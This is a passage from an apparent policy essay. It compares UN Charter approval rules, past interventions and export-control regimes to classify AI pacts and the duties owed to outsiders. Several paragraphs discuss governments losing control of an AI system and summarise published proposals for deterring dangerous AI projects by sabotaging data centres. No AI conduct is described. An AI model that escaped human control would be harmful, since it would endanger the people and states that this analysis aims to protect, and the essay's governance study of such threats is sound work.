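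The Liberian case shows how badly an approval rule can work in an emergency. If ECOWAS had needed a Security Council vote, it would have had to wait for members who refused to discuss the war. The case also suggests a way round the rule that would be useful for AI. If a government lost control of an AI system on its own territory and asked its neighbours to help shut it down, a rule modelled on Chapter VIII would not require them to get outside approval.

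But consent to one operation can end up covering a different one. ECOMOG arrived to monitor a ceasefire, and within weeks its soldiers had orders to drive Taylor's forces out of the capital. By March 1993, estimates of the death toll had reached 150,000.

### Kosovo: no approval at all

From 24 March until 10 June 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia without the consent of its government or authorisation from the UN Security Council. Yugoslav forces had been fighting Albanian separatists in the province of Kosovo and had driven hundreds of thousands of civilians from their homes. The Security Council had already called the situation a threat to peace, but Russia and China opposed the use of force.

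Two days after the bombing started, Russia asked the Council to demand that it stop and lost by 12 votes to three. When Yugoslavia gave way in June, the Council authorised an international military presence in Kosovo and set up a UN administration there, without ruling on whether the bombing was legal. An independent commission led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone and the Swedish politician Carl Tham concluded in 2000 that the campaign had been "illegal but legitimate". The commission considered it illegal because the Council had not approved it, and legitimate because diplomacy had failed and the campaign freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression.

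That verdict excuses one breach of the rule but leaves the rule in place, so the next coalition must also justify itself. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, has published a bolder argument that states should always seek the Council's authorisation, but that the responsibility to act passes to democracies when a few governments block it, especially ones such as Russia or China.

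Any coalition that fails to get approval can make that argument, and its members may be wrong about the facts. In 2003 the United States and Britain said that Iraq was hiding illegal weapons programmes. Hans Blix, who led the UN's inspectors there, told the UN Security Council on 7 March that the remaining work would take months. The invasion began 13 days later, without the Council's explicit authorisation, and the invading armies found no stockpiles. This mistake would be even easier to make about AI, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a dangerous model or running a bank's software. Other governments also remember such exceptions. When President Putin announced the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, he complained that NATO had bombed Belgrade without the Council's permission.

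The approval rule did not stop the interventions in Liberia or Kosovo, but it probably influenced how the governments behaved. ECOWAS relied on an invitation and reported its main decisions, and NATO's members went back to the Security Council to settle what came next. In 2004 a panel appointed by the United Nations Secretary-General proposed a compromise in which regional organisations would seek authorisation for every peace operation, but in some urgent cases could do so after it had begun.

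The African Union's founding rules go further, allowing its members to use force in a member state without the UN Security Council's authorisation, according to Svicevic, a researcher at the University of Johannesburg. After twenty years, they had never done so. A power to act without permission therefore need not lead to frequent interventions, though a shortage of troops and money may explain the African Union's restraint better than caution does.

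### Four kinds of AI pact

This section sorts AI pacts by their main effect on outsiders. The classification and the judgements on the test cases are original analysis, and no government has adopted them.

| Kind of pact | What its members do | Test case | Duty that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-restraint | Limit their own AI development | The United States and China cap training and check each other in secret | Notification |
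| Permissive | Promise to keep their own safety rules weak | Twenty states advertise that they require no safety tests | Coordination, through a common minimum |
| Denial | Refuse chips or models to outsiders | Chip suppliers cut off non-members | Coordination, with reasons and a hearing |
| Coercive | Threaten force or sabotage against outsiders | A coalition threatens a non-member's data centre | Approval |

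As lawyers now read it, the Charter's approval rule would cover only the coercive pact, and only if the threat was military. A denial pact would count as a kind of sanction, which regional bodies impose without approval. A group that controls AI chips should arguably face stricter requirements, because a country under ordinary sanctions can often buy elsewhere, while a handful of countries supply nearly all advanced chips.

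#### A cap with secret checks

Suppose that on 15 December 2026 the United States and China agree that no company in either country will train a model using more than 10²⁷ operations. They publish the limit but keep the inspection methods in a secret annex.

Notification would take the two governments little effort and would give outsiders time to prepare. If the two governments had to consult the UN's Global Dialogue first, the cap could not start before May, and participants who could not see the annex could say little about the part that matters most. An approval rule would let other governments stop the two countries from restraining themselves. Notification is enough here, provided that the annex contains only what the members say it contains.

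A historical precedent makes that condition worrying. In August 1939, Germany and the Soviet Union published a treaty that looked like pure self-restraint, a promise not to attack each other, while a secret protocol divided Poland and much of eastern Europe between them. An annex to an AI cap might likewise commit members to refusing chips to any third country that came near the limit, which would make the agreement a denial pact too.

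The two governments could let someone they both trusted read the annex on their premises, as IAEA inspectors do with sensitive plant designs in Europe. That person could then confirm publicly that the annex dealt only with inspection. Outsiders would have to trust that person, but that is easier than trusting the two governments alone.

#### Twenty states without safety tests

Suppose twenty small states agree not to require safety tests of any AI developer for ten years, and advertise this to attract investment. Each could have chosen weak rules on its own, but the agreement adds a promise that none will tighten its rules later, which a company needs before it spends billions on a data centre.

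The danger to outsiders could be large. In the earlier invented example of ten developers, a safety pact among seven cut the yearly chance of a disaster to about 9 percent. If two of the seven moved to the test-free states and each one's risk rose from 0.5 to 4 percent, the total would rise to about 15 percent, so a few departures could cancel much of the pact's benefit.

Requiring notification would achieve almost nothing, because the twenty states want everyone to know about their offer. Requiring approval looks more useful, and a majority of the UN's members might well refuse it, but the twenty could then withdraw the agreement and pass identical laws, which need nobody else's consent. Any rule that applies only to pacts has this weakness.

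A common minimum standard would address the harm directly, but the twenty would have to accept it, and outsiders would need some way to persuade them. Shipping offers a partial solution. Many shipowners register their vessels in countries with light rules, and no world body can stop those countries from registering them. In 1982, after the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* polluted the coast of Brittany, 14 European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their own ports. They can detain an unsafe ship whatever flag it flies, and they publish lists of the flags with the worst records.

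Governments could treat AI models the same way, barring companies from selling a model in their markets until it passed their tests. That would remove much of the commercial reason to move, but it would not stop a company from publishing a dangerous model's weights for free. Only chip suppliers could put much pressure on such a company beforehand, by making a denial pact of their own.

#### Suppliers that cut off outsiders

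Suppliers have run denial pacts for decades. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using material from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It now has 48 members, who agree on conditions for their exports. Similar groups cover missiles, chemical and biological materials, and conventional arms together with technologies that have both civilian and military uses. All of them decide by consensus, and each government applies the controls through its own laws.

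None of these groups needs a global body's approval, but they have some ties to the UN system. The IAEA circulates the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines to all of its own members, so outsiders can read the conditions. When the Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, it used the nuclear and missile groups' lists to define what no state could sell to that country. In that case, the small groups' rules became binding on every state because the Council had the legitimate authority to require it.

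Outsiders have long complained that the suppliers wrote these rules without them. Joining is also difficult. India applied to the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016 and is still not a member, largely because China objects that India has not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Governments have been less open about chips. In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict exports of advanced chip-making machines, mainly with China in mind. They did not publish the agreement, and outsiders learned the details months later from Dutch and Japanese regulations.

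If the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to sell advanced AI chips only to countries that accept their safety rules, but had to wait for approval, buyers could stock up in the meantime. In the third quarter of 2023, shortly before Dutch export restrictions took full effect, Chinese customers accounted for nearly half of machine sales at ASML, a Dutch manufacturer of chipmaking equipment. Many analysts saw this as stockpiling, although ASML said it was delivering older orders. An approval rule would also be hard to enforce, because countries have no general duty to sell chips to one another and trade law has a broad exception for national security.

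Notification would let outsiders see the conditions but not give them a way to meet them. A duty to coordinate could provide one without delaying the controls. The suppliers would publish the safety rules that a buyer must follow, give reasons when they refused a country, and hear its reply within a fixed time. A country that complied could then buy chips without joining, much as the ozone treaty let non-members that met its limits continue to trade. If the suppliers refused a country that met every condition, others could reasonably suspect that they were protecting their own companies rather than safety.

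An exemption for ordinary uses would require some checks on what buyers do with the chips. Even 10,000 H100 chips, a plausible order for a national research centre, could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in well under a year. The suppliers could require buyers to report how they use large clusters, but would have a weaker case for refusing chips to a hospital that wanted to run an existing model.

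If the members develop a model that finds flaws in software, keeping it from outsiders may protect everyone from criminals, but it also leaves outsiders' hospitals and power stations with flaws that the members have already repaired in their own. Consultation should therefore cover what the members will give outsiders instead, such as a warning about each flaw or repaired software.

#### A threat against a data centre

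The best-known proposal for deterrence by sabotage does not require a pact. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state that bid aggressively for dominance through AI would face preventive sabotage by its rivals. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.) They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. Rivals would have reason to act because they would be in danger if the project succeeded or if its owner lost control of it. The paper recommends making the situation more stable by communicating clearly how each side would respond, placing data centres far from cities and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them.

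The research group MIRI is less confident. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of war under such threats as high and the risk of losing control of AI as moderate. They think stability depends on whether states can monitor and interfere with their rivals' projects, and on how long a rival would need to complete a dangerous project in secret. Security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough to let rival governments in. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage, deterrence would rest on threats of missile attack and be dangerously unstable.

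Two rivals could reduce these risks by agreement. Barnett and Scher ask whether states should write their red lines into a treaty, and suggest a ban on putting data centres in bunkers or submarines. They compare this with the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences to keep nuclear deterrence stable. Such a treaty would mostly be a self-restraint pact, because each side would accept a risk to its own facilities.

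A coalition that threatens a country outside it acts without that country's consent. Suppose six states threaten to destroy a seventh state's data centre unless it is shut down within two weeks. Requiring notification would add little, because a threat works only if the target knows about it. Consultation might prevent a mistake, especially if the coalition had to present its evidence to neutral experts and the target could respond by admitting inspectors. But if consultation were the only duty, the coalition could still attack after hearing the target's response.

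This is the only test case in which approval seems right, and the UN Charter already requires it for military force. Article 2 prohibits both threats and attacks, except in lawful self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. A training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, so it would not seem to justify self-defence. The law is less clear on sabotage by computer, because lawyers disagree about whether an operation that breaks nothing physical counts as force. A rule for AI would therefore have to name sabotage explicitly, and governments could still carry it out secretly and deny it.

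Requiring approval would do the most harm in a real emergency. After Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the Security Council condemned the invasion the same day, but it did not authorise force until 29 November, 119 days later. A large computing cluster can finish a very large training run in a few weeks. A coalition that was certain of disaster would probably act without permission, as NATO did over Kosovo, and hope that others forgave it. Whether its members were right to be certain would matter more than any rule, and only inspectors could help them find out beforehand.

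### Who decides how much harm a pact can do

Members of a pact will naturally describe it as harmless. They might present a ban on chip exports as protecting the supply chain, or a promise to avoid safety tests as supporting innovation. ECOWAS called its soldiers in Liberia a monitoring group even while they were fighting to take a city.

A checklist of effects would be harder to evade than a general description, because a false answer to a specific question is easier to expose than a flattering summary. Members could answer a few factual questions when they file an agreement, such as whether it stops them from selling something to outsiders, prevents them from tightening their own rules, or allows action on another state's territory. One agreement might do several of these things, so the duty should apply to each clause separately. A training cap could then take effect at once while a clause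 on chip exports went to consultation.

If outsiders dispute an answer, none of the bodies that might settle the dispute is ideal. The UN's Scientific Panel could assess whether a pact increased a risk, but it is instructed not to prescribe policy and cannot deal with military AI. The International Court of Justice has classified an operation before, in the Suez case, and the General Assembly can ask it for an opinion. Such opinions are not binding, though, and the one on climate change took 28 months, from March 2023 to July 2025. A group of states could write their own arbitration clause, but the states most likely to make harmful pacts would be the least likely to sign it.

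The most practical starting point is to let members classify their own pact and let any outsider publicly challenge that classification. The pact would stay in force during a challenge, but its members would have to respond within, say, 30 days, and a panel of arbitrators could rule later if both sides agreed. This would give outsiders less recourse than a court, but governments could start without a new treaty.

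### When the judges are also parties

The strictest duty in this system is the one the strongest states can escape most easily, because a permanent member of the Security Council that joined in threatening a data centre could veto any attempt to condemn the threat.

The Charter's rule against judging one's own case does not cover enforcement. Under Article 27, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement but may vote when the Council decides on the use of force, so a permanent member can vote on its own request to use force against another state.

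The 2004 panel appointed by the United Nations Secretary-General wanted the permanent members to use the veto only where their vital interests were at stake, and to promise not to use it in cases of genocide or large-scale human rights abuse. It also proposed an "indicative" vote before the formal one, in which members would state their positions publicly and a veto would have no effect. A government that later blocked the resolution would already have shown how isolated it was. Since 2022 the General Assembly has met within ten working days of any veto to debate it. Both measures leave the veto in place but make using it more embarrassing.

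Abolishing the approval rule because it seems unfair would leave coalitions less restrained. A great power can already ignore the Council if it accepts the political consequences, and abolition would reduce those consequences for everyone. It would also free middle-sized coalitions, which the rule now restrains to some extent. The stronger criticism is that the rule is unlikely to offer much protection when the United States or China is making the threat.

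### Deadlines, silence and later review

Some of the delay and unfairness comes from how governments write an approval rule, and they could write a better one.

*Expiry dates* reverse the effect of a veto. When the Council banned arms deliveries to Liberia in 1992, the ban was to last "until the Security Council decides otherwise", so any permanent member could have kept it in place by voting against its removal. When the Council authorised an African force in the Central African Republic in 2013, it set a limit of 12 months and a review after six, so the force's supporters needed a new decision to extend it, which any permanent member could veto. A denial pact could work the same way. Controls on chips would start immediately, to prevent stockpiling, and lapse after a year unless the suppliers heard outsiders' complaints and publicly renewed the controls. The suppliers could renew them for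 bad reasons, but they would have to state their reasons every year.

*Approval by silence* is quick, but it depends on somebody being free to object. In 1962 the Organization of American States backed the American naval blockade of Cuba during the missile crisis, and some American government lawyers argued that the Security Council had authorised the blockade by failing to disapprove it. The United States could have vetoed any disapproval, so the Council's silence was very weak evidence of approval. The method should never cover threats of force, but it suits agreements whose members cannot block an objection, such as a regional pact to share AI testers that a majority of some wider body could refuse within 60 days.

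*Review after the fact* lets a group act in time and answer for it later, as the 2004 panel suggested for urgent peace operations. It is most useful when members can undo what they did. Suppliers can resume chip sales and perhaps compensate a country they cut off by mistake, but deaths from an attack on a data centre are irreversible.

In June 1981 Israel bombed a reactor near Baghdad that it believed Iraq would use to make nuclear weapons. Twelve days later the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack and said that Iraq was entitled to redress, but Israel never paid any. A coalition that attacked a data centre could make a later review more serious by promising beforehand to let neutral inspectors examine the site and to pay for the damage if they found nothing dangerous. If its members were as sure of their evidence as they claimed, they would expect to pay little.
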